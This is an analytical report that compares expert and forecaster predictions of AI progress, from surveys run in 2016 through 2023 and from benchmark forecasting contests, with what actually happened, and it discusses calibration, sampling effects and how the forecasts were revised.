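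The large gap in text and code may be a single surprise that affected several milestones at once. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander reports that judges credited five of the survey's milestones to one system, ChatGPT. A forecaster who in 2016 failed to foresee capable language models would have been wrong about all five. This dependence also makes the accurate total less impressive, because if language models had come two years later, the count in early 2023 might have been five or six, and the experts would have looked too optimistic.

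An earlier check by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared the 2016 forecasts with events up to January 2022, counting only milestones that had been publicly achieved. The forecasts implied about four, with a 95% interval of one to seven, but only two had been achieved, Atari and poker. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if anything the experts seemed to have expected slightly faster progress than occurred. A year later, after ChatGPT's release and under a looser standard of judgment, they seemed to have expected progress to be slightly slower than it was.

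### Was the forecast "just right"?

Alexander wrote the best-known review of the 2016 forecasts. He compared the year by which the experts gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening with the year it happened. Six milestones came earlier than expected and six came later. He found it hard to conclude that the experts had been anything but "just right" about the pace of progress. He was particularly impressed by their forecast that AI would manage a high-school essay in 2023, the year he judged it had done so.

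The dates in his table don't quite support the even split. By this report's count, six milestones were early, two were on time and eight were late, if half a year behind counts as late. Five of the eight late ones had not happened when he wrote, so nobody could say how late they would be.

A bigger problem is that he, like Levermore, used the answers to only one form of the question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the medians for both forms. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing the essay gave a median of seven years, or 2023. Those asked for the chance that AI would do it within ten years gave a median of 25%. The published paper's combined forecast is 2026, and by that forecast AI wrote the essay three years early.

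Using the combined dates for every milestone, at least nine of those that Alexander marks as reached came earlier than forecast, although poker was early by only about half a year. Only four milestones were overdue by June 2023, all of them games or laundry (own arithmetic). On these dates, the experts' forecasts were too late more often than too early. The apparent absence of bias came partly from using the half of the sample that gave earlier dates.

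The six milestones that Alexander counts as early also all had a median answer of exactly ten years. So did nine other tasks, including assembling any LEGO set and running a 5-kilometer race on two legs, which means that nearly half the list got the same round number. Ten years is a reasonable way to say "not soon, but not remote", and with so few respondents per task, a median may not be able to convey more than that. But with so many identical answers, it is less surprising that the forecasts contained almost no information about the order of events. Alexander suspected something similar when he compared the 2016 answers with those of the next round. He wondered whether respondents pick a wait that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever the year, and whether the 2016 group was partly lucky that events happened close to its round numbers.

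The ten-year forecasts from the other form came due in mid-2026. Adding up the median chances implies about 13 milestones by then, while the fixed-probabilities answers imply about 18 (own arithmetic). The two halves of the sample therefore differed by about five milestones over only ten years, so a count that made one half look well calibrated would make the other look biased.

The largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to routinely prove publishable theorems within ten years. In January 2026, a forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the prediction seemed to have failed, the forecaster writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. One such paper would not meet the 2016 description,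 which requires a machine to work routinely and on its own, and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. But the combined forecast for that milestone was about 2060, which is already hard to reconcile with a dispute in 2026 over whether AI has come close.

### The 2019 survey

For the early years, the best evidence of when experts began to change their minds is the survey Zhang and colleagues ran in autumn 2019, since outcomes can't show this. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and used the forecasts of 296.

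Respondents in this new sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same method of combining answers gives 2058 for the 2016 respondents, a little earlier than the 2061 that Grace's team published. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, since it required machines to outperform the median paid worker on only 90% of economically relevant tasks. If respondents paid attention to the wording, their slightly later date for an easier target suggests that the field had become a little less optimistic, but the difference is far too small to be sure.

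Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, keeping the original HLMI definition for this group. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match usable forecasts from both years for 49 of them. The forecast date for HLMI among these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076.

About 3.35 years had passed, so the expected wait should have fallen from 46 years to about 43. Instead it rose to about 57, which means the panel's predicted date moved 14 years later. If progress had outrun the panel's expectations, we would expect the date to have moved earlier. HLMI's failure to arrive by 2019 can't explain the shift, because in 2016 the same people had given it only a 0.6% chance of arriving by 2025.

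The one-off-gain formula would imply from these dates that AI systems had become less capable since 2016, which is false. If the panel really changed its mind, its members must have come to expect slower progress or to think HLMI was harder to reach than they had thought. The misjudged-pace formula implies that they had expected about 1.3 times as much progress as they now believed had happened (own arithmetic).

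But the panel as a whole probably did not change its mind. Of the 49 people, 27 answered the fixed-probabilities form, and their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. The passage of time would account for about half of that fall, so these respondents had become slightly more optimistic, if they had changed at all. The whole move to 2076 comes from the other 22, who answered the fixed-years form. The median chance they gave of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, even though the 40 years now ended three years later.

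The p-value for the combined panel is about 0.1, meaning that a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten if nothing had changed, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the panel's views shifted. The people who replied were also not quite typical, since 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

The panel is therefore poor evidence that experts became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, but somewhat better evidence that they did not become much more optimistic. If progress had seemed far ahead of schedule to them, at least one of the two samples would probably have given an earlier date for HLMI, and neither did. The experts seem to have thought that progress in those three years, which included the first large language models, was roughly what they had expected or a little less.

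The forecasts for narrow tasks complicate this, because the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. The 2019 questions asked when someone would publicly achieve each task, which is a harder standard than feasibility and should have made the dates later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language processing may explain the change for the novel.

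The recontacted respondents, by contrast, predicted longer waits for the narrow tasks in the fixed-probabilities form, and this time the change was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The harder standard could explain this. The new sample's earlier dates may also have come from new people in the field rather than from changed minds. This part of the panel had only 41 people, with fewer than ten pairs of forecasts for any one task, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

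Optimistic forecasts about narrow tasks were not necessarily accurate either. The 2019 respondents expected AI to outperform professional testers on all Atari games by 2024, about nine years earlier than the 2016 group did when Zhang and colleagues combine both groups' answers in the same way. Five or six months after the 2019 group answered, DeepMind published Agent57, which outperformed the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the test set.

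## Forecasts of test scores made in 2021 and 2022, against the results

Forecasts of a score on a fixed test leave less room for dispute than forecasts of the 2016 milestones did. When the date comes, anyone can compare the forecast with the best published score, so measuring the surprise doesn't require a second round of forecasts.

### Steinhardt's first contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks tested vision. The other two tested language models: MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.

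The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 took part, earning an average of about $20 per forecast. They were professional forecasters rather than AI researchers, so their predictions are only indirect evidence of what AI experts foresaw.

The table gives the forecasters' central predictions from 2021 for the two language tests. The foreseen share, calculated for this report, is the gain they expected divided by the actual gain.

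| Test and date | Score in 2021 | Forecast | Result | Foreseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 56% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% | 22% |

Both 2022 results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, they had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely, as the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper point out in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023). Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, which may partly explain the misses. One forecaster thought a wider interval might have included the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result.

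The MMLU share is uncertain because the starting score of 44% is GPT-3's from September 2020, and the best score a year later may have been higher. If it was 49%, for instance, the forecasters foresaw 44% of the gain instead of 56%.

The choice of scale matters more for MATH than for MMLU, where the log-odds scale gives 54%, almost the same as before. On MATH, the forecasters expected the score to rise slowly at first and then faster, reaching 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They expected AI systems to take nearly four years to reach 50%, but the systems took less than one. The forecasters foresaw about 23% of the gain to June 2022 if it is measured in years of expected progress, and 26% on the log-odds scale. About a quarter is a fairer figure than 13%, because they never expected equal gains in points each year.

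Luck also contributed to the size of the first-year miss. A single system, Minerva, raised the published record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, and Planned Obsolescence dates the Minerva paper to June 29, 2022, one day before the deadline. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast would have been slightly too high. The June 2023 score is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a single day. The 2021 forecast for that date was almost 49 points too low.

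These forecasters had a respectable reason to predict a low score. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the test, had said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety underestimated progress too. The 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

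There is much less evidence about what AI researchers expected. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he was surprised the forecasters put MATH above 50% by 2025, and that his own range might not have included a score that high. He believed most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. He may well have been right, but he is one person, and he judged his colleagues' views from informal conversations. Cotra and Piper looked for other advance predictions from machine-learning researchers and found none.

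### The second year

In July 2022, after the first results came in, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. He had expected too little progress on MMLU and slightly too much on MATH, which puts his foreseen share for MATH above 100%. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

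The Hypermind forecasters did worse despite having a month longer. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published techniques would give 74.2%. The score in June 2022 was 67.5%, so they foresaw only 26% of the gain that followed (own arithmetic), a smaller share than in the first year. The MATH result, however, fell within their range. They seem to have corrected for their very large first-year miss on MATH but not for their moderate one on MMLU.

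Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible ways to improve scores on MATH and found it easy to imagine that together they would add 14 points. He later estimated the actual gain at 18 points. By his estimate, a larger model, more training data and a better balance between the two added about 11 points, training on step-by-step solutions added another eight, and having less specialized mathematical training than Minerva cost the new system about one. He had foreseen most of this, but had forgotten that bigger models usually get more data.

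Steinhardt would probably have looked too cautious if the contest had counted a second result from the paper that set the 2023 record on MATH. The paper described a way of choosing among many candidate answers that added about 10 points, which would have brought the score to near 80%. The contest excluded that result because the method relied on training data that the rules did not allow.

Laboratories can also measure scores months before publishing them. One Hypermind participant, commenting on Steinhardt's review, said they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of the progress that other participants were trying to forecast may already have happened.

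*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the two years of results that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, while superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, kept forecasting too low. The claim about superforecasters has some support, but the claim about researchers rests on comparing hallway remarks from one year with written forecasts from the next. Steinhardt suspects that this change in method explains much of the difference, because people think harder when they have to write down a number that someone will check.

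### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group of experts did make numerical forecasts in 2022. Over the four months ending on October 31, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed groups and could revise their answers. FRI rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

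The forecasters finished after Minerva was made public and a month before ChatGPT was released. FRI has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known, and gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI systems later achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

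| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the three tests, these figures are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score would be close to zero. If so, the experts did not do badly, because a sound forecaster should see a result in the top quarter of their forecast distribution about one time in four. If the three tests were independent and the forecasts sound, results at least this surprising overall would occur about 28% of the time for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters (own arithmetic, using Fisher's method of combining probabilities). Both percentages should be higher, because the same general improvements in language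 models raised all three scores. The superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low, but the three test scores alone can't establish a bias in the experts' forecasts.

Steinhardt reports that the experts' median forecast for MATH was a score of 80% in June 2024. The record was 50.3% when they finished forecasting, so they expected a gain of almost 30 points out of a possible 50. Whatever the result, they foresaw at least about 60% of the progress in points (own arithmetic). This was better than in 2021 partly because a test at 50% has less room for surprises than a test at 7%. But the experts had also learned from Minerva, and more quickly than the superforecasters, whose first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, even though AI had already reached 50%.

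The Olympiad forecasts were much worse. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gives the experts' date for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as 2030 and the superforecasters' as 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Assuming steady progress, the experts expected AI to be a little over a third of the way there by then, and the superforecasters about a fifth (own arithmetic). The forecasters had just seen the best score on high-school contest problems rise by more than 40 points, but they took this into account much less when forecasting the harder competition than when forecasting the next score on the same test.

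The questions about climate technology make me doubt that the experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters because they knew more about it. Progress in climate technology was slower than both groups expected, and the experts overestimated it more. They forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and this happened to be right for AI.

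Across all the scored questions, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The rules' success is therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict fast-moving AI scores. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

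### The survey after the tournament

Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent the participants a follow-up survey. ChatGPT came out on November 30, so repeating the tournament's questions could have shown whether the same experts had changed their minds. But FRI did not ask again for any of the arrival dates, so we don't know how they would have changed. In the tournament, the superforecasters had given 2060, and the AI experts 2046, as the arrival date for an AI system that could pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine.

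The results in Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, allow a direct comparison of forecasts on one AI question. FRI asked twice for the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, which would be a sign of AI transforming it. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%. The median for all experts fell from 16.9% to 10%, and for AI experts from 25% to 5%.

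The AI experts' median may have fallen because new people joined the group, rather than because ChatGPT made the experts much less impressed with AI. Only five AI experts answered the question in the tournament, so the median was one person's answer, the third-highest. In the survey, 23 answered. Even if none of the original five changed their minds, the median would still fall to 5% if 12 of the 18 newcomers gave an answer of 5% or a little less. Some of the replies also came in before ChatGPT's release. Comparing only the AI experts who answered both times would leave just five pairs of answers.

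The wording also changed the answers more than any plausible news would. In the same survey, the AI experts gave a median chance of 15% that this growth would happen by 2070 when the question called it "transformative AI". They gave a median of 5% for the same growth by 2100 when the question didn't use that phrase. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. With a gap that large within one survey, only a very large shift between two surveys, or many more participants, would show a real change of mind. FRI also didn't pay participants for accuracy in the follow-up, and they no longer discussed the questions with one another.

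### Were experts surprised?

Cotra and Piper argue in Planned Obsolescence that recent AI progress surprised experts. They cite Steinhardt's first contest and his remarks at the time, along with the 2022 survey of AI researchers, who gave dates years away for things that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did within months. They also cite what researchers said afterward. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent people in the field, told a Senate committee that the leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, and described feeling something close to terror. Many academics had privately told Cotra milder versions of the same thing.

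I think they are right about language models in 2021 and 2022, though the evidence is uneven. Steinhardt's contest provides the most exact evidence, but it hardly involves AI experts. The experts' remarks came after the event, so they can't show what share of the field had expected less. Cotra and Piper also accept that forecasts of MATH and MMLU improved after the first year. They object that people who had adjusted to higher test scores still failed to foresee what the same systems could do in practice.

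Low forecasts of training budgets may help explain the low forecasts of test scores. Both groups in the FRI tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the tournament's full results commented that the experts' forecasts started much higher and fell after discussion. Someone who expects budgets to stay flat will expect slower gains from bigger models, and Steinhardt estimated that bigger models with more data produced more than half of the 2023 gain on MATH. But low budget forecasts can't be the whole explanation, since the experts who made them still predicted the test scores fairly well.

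Steinhardt chose his four tests before anyone knew the results, so he can't have picked them for their fast progress. Cotra and Piper discuss only the two language tests, as they say in a footnote, and the other two look different. On a test of recognizing actions in videos, the forecast for June 2022 was only slightly too low, at 73.0% against a result of 75.3%. On a test of classifying images that someone had altered to fool the system, the forecast was too high, at 70.4% against 66.6%. These two results don't weaken a claim about language models, but they are a reason not to extend it to AI in general.

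New benchmarks also introduce a selection effect that is harder to avoid, because researchers build them out of problems that current systems fail. Scores therefore start low, and the record score can't fall. In 2021, the forecasters could have overestimated the MATH score by at most about six points, if nothing had improved, but they could have underestimated it by 87. Large misses on a new, hard test will nearly always be underestimates, and they will make up most of the total when points are added across tests. This doesn't excuse the 90% intervals, since a forecaster who understood the problem would have extended them upward as far as the software allowed.

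The evidence from a broader set of questions is more mixed. A check of 64 Metaculus questions that had resolved by July 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Steinhardt's contest, cites the check in its 2023 analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts. A forecaster in that contest uses the same finding in *Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020-2022* to argue against reading too much into MATH and MMLU. He considers those two more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh 64 others.

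His caution about a handful of tests is sensible. But those 64 questions had all resolved before Steinhardt's contest opened, so they can't show whether forecasts were too low in the two years that followed. The questions and the two checks of the 2016 survey, one before ChatGPT and one after, are consistent with forecasters expecting slightly too much progress before 2022 and too little once language models took off.

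## The large revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

The largest change in the published forecasts came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released their own chatbots.

The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. About fourteen months later, the new sample put that date at 2047. The date for FAOL moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues point out that the HLMI date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

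Forecasts for the narrow tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks on both lists, the forecast date moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, with 21 dates moving earlier and 11 later. In a chart caption, Grace and colleagues write that many milestones "moved substantially earlier", which is true of HLMI, FAOL and a handful of tasks but overstates the change for the average task.

The table applies the formulas for a one-off gain and for a misjudged pace to these revisions, using a gap of fourteen months between the rounds. The last figure assumes that the average task was eight years away in 2022 (own arithmetic).

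| Milestone | Date in 2022 | Date in 2023 | Revision | Foreseen if one-off gain | Foreseen if pace misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years | 8% | 65% |
| FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years | 2% | 66% |
| Average of 32 tasks | – | – | 1.0 year | 54% | 88% |

If AI systems improved only as much as experts had expected, and experts raised only their forecasts of progress in later years, the foreseen share is 100% in every row.

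The 54% for the average task is imprecise because the published dates are calculated as if the rounds were exactly a year apart. Each date is the calendar year of the survey plus the forecast wait (24 years from 2023 gives 2047), so a date that moved one year earlier means the wait fell by two years. The midpoints of the two rounds are about 1.3 years apart, and with that gap the experts foresaw nearly two thirds of the progress.

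The average revision is also subject to sampling error. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 years, but a standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies a standard error of 0.35 years. With the larger figure, the 95% interval is 0.3 to 1.7 years for the revision and 41% to 79% for the foreseen share (own arithmetic).

### Why a one-off gain doesn't fit

The one-off-gain formula treats the whole revision as progress that AI systems had already made by the second survey. The expected part of the progress is fourteen months for every milestone, but the forecast date of a distant milestone can easily move by decades. When that date moves a lot, the expected share is almost certain to be tiny.

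Taken literally, the formula implies that in fourteen months AI systems made about 14 years' worth of the expected progress toward HLMI, 49 years' worth toward FAOL, and 2.2 years' worth toward the average task. These estimates can't all describe the same gain. A gain of 13 years would also have enabled machines to do most of the narrow tasks, yet the 2023 respondents still expected many of those to take several more years.

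The early part of the HLMI forecast supports the same conclusion. The date by which HLMI has a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. A one-off gain of 13 years would have moved it to 2016. If everyone had instead shortened their whole wait by the same proportion, it would have moved to about 2027, as it did. For FAOL, the same calculation gives a 10% date of 2041, compared with 2037 in the survey (own arithmetic). A proportional change fits both forecasts reasonably well, but it can't show whether the faster pace had already begun or respondents only expected it.

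Respondents also reported whether progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. In 2022, 56% said it had, compared with 60% in 2023 and 67% in 2016. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so a burst of progress in the most recent year should have shown up in these answers. A rise of four points is hard to reconcile with 14 years of progress in 14 months. But the question was only whether progress had sped up, not by how much, so a further speedup could have left the answers of people who already thought progress was accelerating unchanged.

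### Whether distant milestones moved more

If the pace of progress changed, the revision should be larger for tasks that were forecast to be further away. Grace and colleagues report the change for each task among the half of the sample who were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach them. They removed the most extreme answers, then compared the average number of years until a 50% chance that AI could do the task in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

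The table shows the results for seven milestones, ordered by how long respondents in 2016 expected to wait for each. Measuring distance by this 2016 wait avoids the false slope that noise in the 2022 date creates when that date is on both axes.

| Milestone | Wait in 2016 (years) | Fall in wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.1 |
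| Fold laundry | 6 | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| High-school history essay | 10 | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Bestselling novel | 33 | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Publishable mathematical theorems | 43 | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| HLMI | 45 | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 122 | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The passage of time alone should have shortened every wait by about 1.2 years. The waits for the three nearest milestones fell by no more than that, while the waits for the novel, HLMI and FAOL fell by far more. So revisions did tend to be larger for more distant milestones.

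The forecast for mathematical theorems is a clear exception. In the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, the 2023 wait for that milestone is 22 years. If the wait was also about 22 years in 2022, and the experts had misjudged the pace by as much as their HLMI dates imply, it should have fallen by about nine years (own arithmetic), which is outside the interval. The forecast for the novel, by contrast, moved too far. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait fell by more than half, bringing the date to about 2030, whereas the wait for HLMI fell by a little over a third.

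Subject matter explains part of this. For the 14 tasks that involve text, code, question answering, translation or speech, the forecast wait fell by an average of 2.5 years, about 1.3 years more than the time between the surveys. For the other 18, which cover games, images, robotics, mathematics, physics and music, it fell by an average of 1.0 year, slightly less than the time between the surveys (own arithmetic). The difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the tasks are independent, which they aren't quite, because each respondent answered for four of them. The grouping is the one already used for the 2016 forecasts, so nobody chose it to fit these revisions.

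Judging by the order of the tasks in the paper's chart, the 11 whose forecasts moved later include five games, laundry and LEGO assembly. That makes sense if respondents were reacting to language models. A straight line fitted to all 32 tasks would therefore combine tasks whose forecasts moved earlier with these 11.

Very few of the changes for individual tasks are clear. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the wait between the rounds, at the usual 5% level, for seven of the 32 tasks, all with shorter waits. But a shorter wait is a surprise only if it fell by more than 1.2 years. By that standard, only the novel task has an interval entirely on the side of an earlier date. Three tasks have intervals entirely on the side of a later one: Angry Birds, StarCraft, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. With 32 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two such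 results, so each is weak evidence.

The forecast for HLMI moved much earlier while those for robotics and mathematics hardly moved. This is puzzling, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the slowest tasks should decide the date. One possible explanation is that respondents expect AI to speed up AI research. AI Impacts reports that the date for fully automating the work of AI researchers moved a quarter of a century earlier. Among the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, the expected wait fell by 22 years for AI researchers, six for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople, and it didn't fall for truck drivers. Someone who now expects machines to take over research much sooner could reasonably expect HLMI sooner too, without thinking that today's robots had improved.

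In that case, much of the revision would concern the years ahead, and the experts could have foreseen most of the progress up to 2023. But the answers to other questions give this explanation little support. The survey asked how likely it is that AI doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in both rounds. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI also stayed at 20%.

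### How little the slope can tell us

The straight-line method doesn't give a reliable estimate of the foreseen share when applied to HLMI and FAOL, even though they have dates for both rounds and lie far apart. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.34 and an intercept of 0.8 years, which gives a share of 50%, between the extremes.

If the 2023 survey had put HLMI at 2048 instead of 2047, the intercept would be −0.6 years, meaning that AI systems had gained less than the experts expected, and the foreseen share would be about 400%. If it had put HLMI at 2046, the foreseen share would be 27%. A one-year change in a date decades away therefore changes the answer from "half foreseen" to "less progress than expected" if the date is later, or "mostly a surprise" if it is earlier (own arithmetic).

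The 2022 date for HLMI has already changed by this much. Grace and colleagues first reported it as 2059, and they explain in a footnote to the preprint that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. With the 2059 date, the intercept is slightly below zero and the foreseen share is nearly 120%.

The FAOL revision adds much more uncertainty. Even if we treat the HLMI figure as exact, the interval for the fall in the FAOL wait, 13 to 62 years, allows slopes from about zero to nearly 0.5. A slope of zero means no change of pace, and a slope of 0.5 means progress will be twice as fast as the experts had thought.

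A more basic problem is that the revision can be larger for more distant milestones even if nobody has changed their mind about the pace of progress, because the combined forecast rises more slowly for those milestones. The 2022 curve for HLMI rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between its 10% and 50% points, while the curve for FAOL rose by only about 0.35. The same change in the average probability therefore moves the FAOL date almost four times as far as the HLMI date.

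The two revisions are about the same size when measured in probability. If the 2022 curves rose evenly between those points, respondents that year gave about a 33% chance to HLMI by 2047 and to FAOL by 2116. In 2023 both chances were 50%. The average probability therefore rose by about 17 points for each, although the 50% date moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL (own arithmetic).

A minority of respondents changing their minds could produce a 17-point rise, especially for FAOL, where many answers are close to 0% or 100%. If one respondent in six had switched from near certainty that FAOL would not arrive by 2116 to near certainty that it would, the published date would have moved by 48 years even if nobody else had changed their view. The linear model treats the combined date as the forecast of a single typical expert, who may not exist.

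### Whether the new sample caused the change

The most obvious change in the sample is the expansion from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents from the original two venues and those from the other four gave HLMI dates only a quarter of a year apart. Their FAOL dates were 6.3 years apart, but even that whole difference would explain only about an eighth of the 48-year revision.

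For nearly all the narrow tasks, the two groups differed by less than 0.6 years. The main exception was outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, where they differed by 4.5 years. That is larger than any plausible revision for a task expected so soon, so the change in its date between the rounds is weak evidence that experts revised their forecasts.

The mix of people can also change within a venue. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these people to including only them, the date would have moved by only about 11 years, less than the actual 13. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or number of citations on the HLMI date. These checks used only a few hundred people, so they could have missed a moderate effect,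 but an influx of newcomers is unlikely to have produced most of the revision.

The response rate changed little, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023. If the excitement about ChatGPT had drawn in many people with strong views, we might have expected it to rise. The share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% to 95%, but this seems not to have affected how many people answered the main questions. In both rounds, about 62% of respondents gave a usable answer about HLMI and about 28% gave one about FAOL (own arithmetic).

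Some groups were less likely to respond to the 2023 survey. People working in industry, for example, were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This would affect the size of the revision only if the imbalance was different in 2022, because the same bias in both surveys would shift both dates by about the same amount.

The two forms of the question can't explain the revision either, because the team assigned them at random in each round. The 2023 respondents who answered the fixed-years form, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, still sooner than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both forms combined. The forms alone could move the date by 13 years only if the share of respondents answering the fixed-probabilities form had risen by about 75 percentage points.

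Chance may have played a larger part in the FAOL revision. The FAOL date was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, so it moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, for a net change of 22 years earlier. Only 202 people gave usable answers in 2022. Sampling noise could shift the average probability from a group that size by six or seven percentage points in either direction, which is close to 20 years on a curve this flat (own arithmetic). If the 2022 sample gave unusually late dates by chance, part of the 48-year change was a correction of that error.

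The size of the FAOL revision is also hard to reconcile with the respondents' other answers. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates shrank from 104 years to 69, which would suggest that respondents now expected much faster progress after HLMI, but their median answers about that period barely changed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the gap so implausible that he would mostly disregard the 2116 date, except to compare it with other answers to similar wording. Compared this way, the FAOL answers probably do show a real shift toward earlier dates, since the change is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but 48 years is not a good measure of its size.

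For HLMI, the evidence of a real change is much stronger. The p-value is 0.0001, and none of the changes in the sample looks large enough to explain the drop. Even at the low end of the interval, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 7.6 years, although only about 1.2 years passed between the surveys.

Respondents in 2023 were more optimistic than those in 2022, but many of their dates were still later than those given in 2016. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, while in 2023 the 10% date was 2027. Grace and colleagues also compare the 2023 dates for 18 of the narrow tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later.

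### Milestones that machines had already reached

Some readers of the 2022 results complained that respondents had put milestones years in the future when machines had already reached them or would do so within months. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted the Atari and poker milestones as achieved before the 2022 survey began, but the combined forecasts in both surveys still put them in the future. In the fixed-probabilities half, the average predicted wait for the Atari milestone was 0.4 years longer in 2023 than in 2022, a difference well within the noise.

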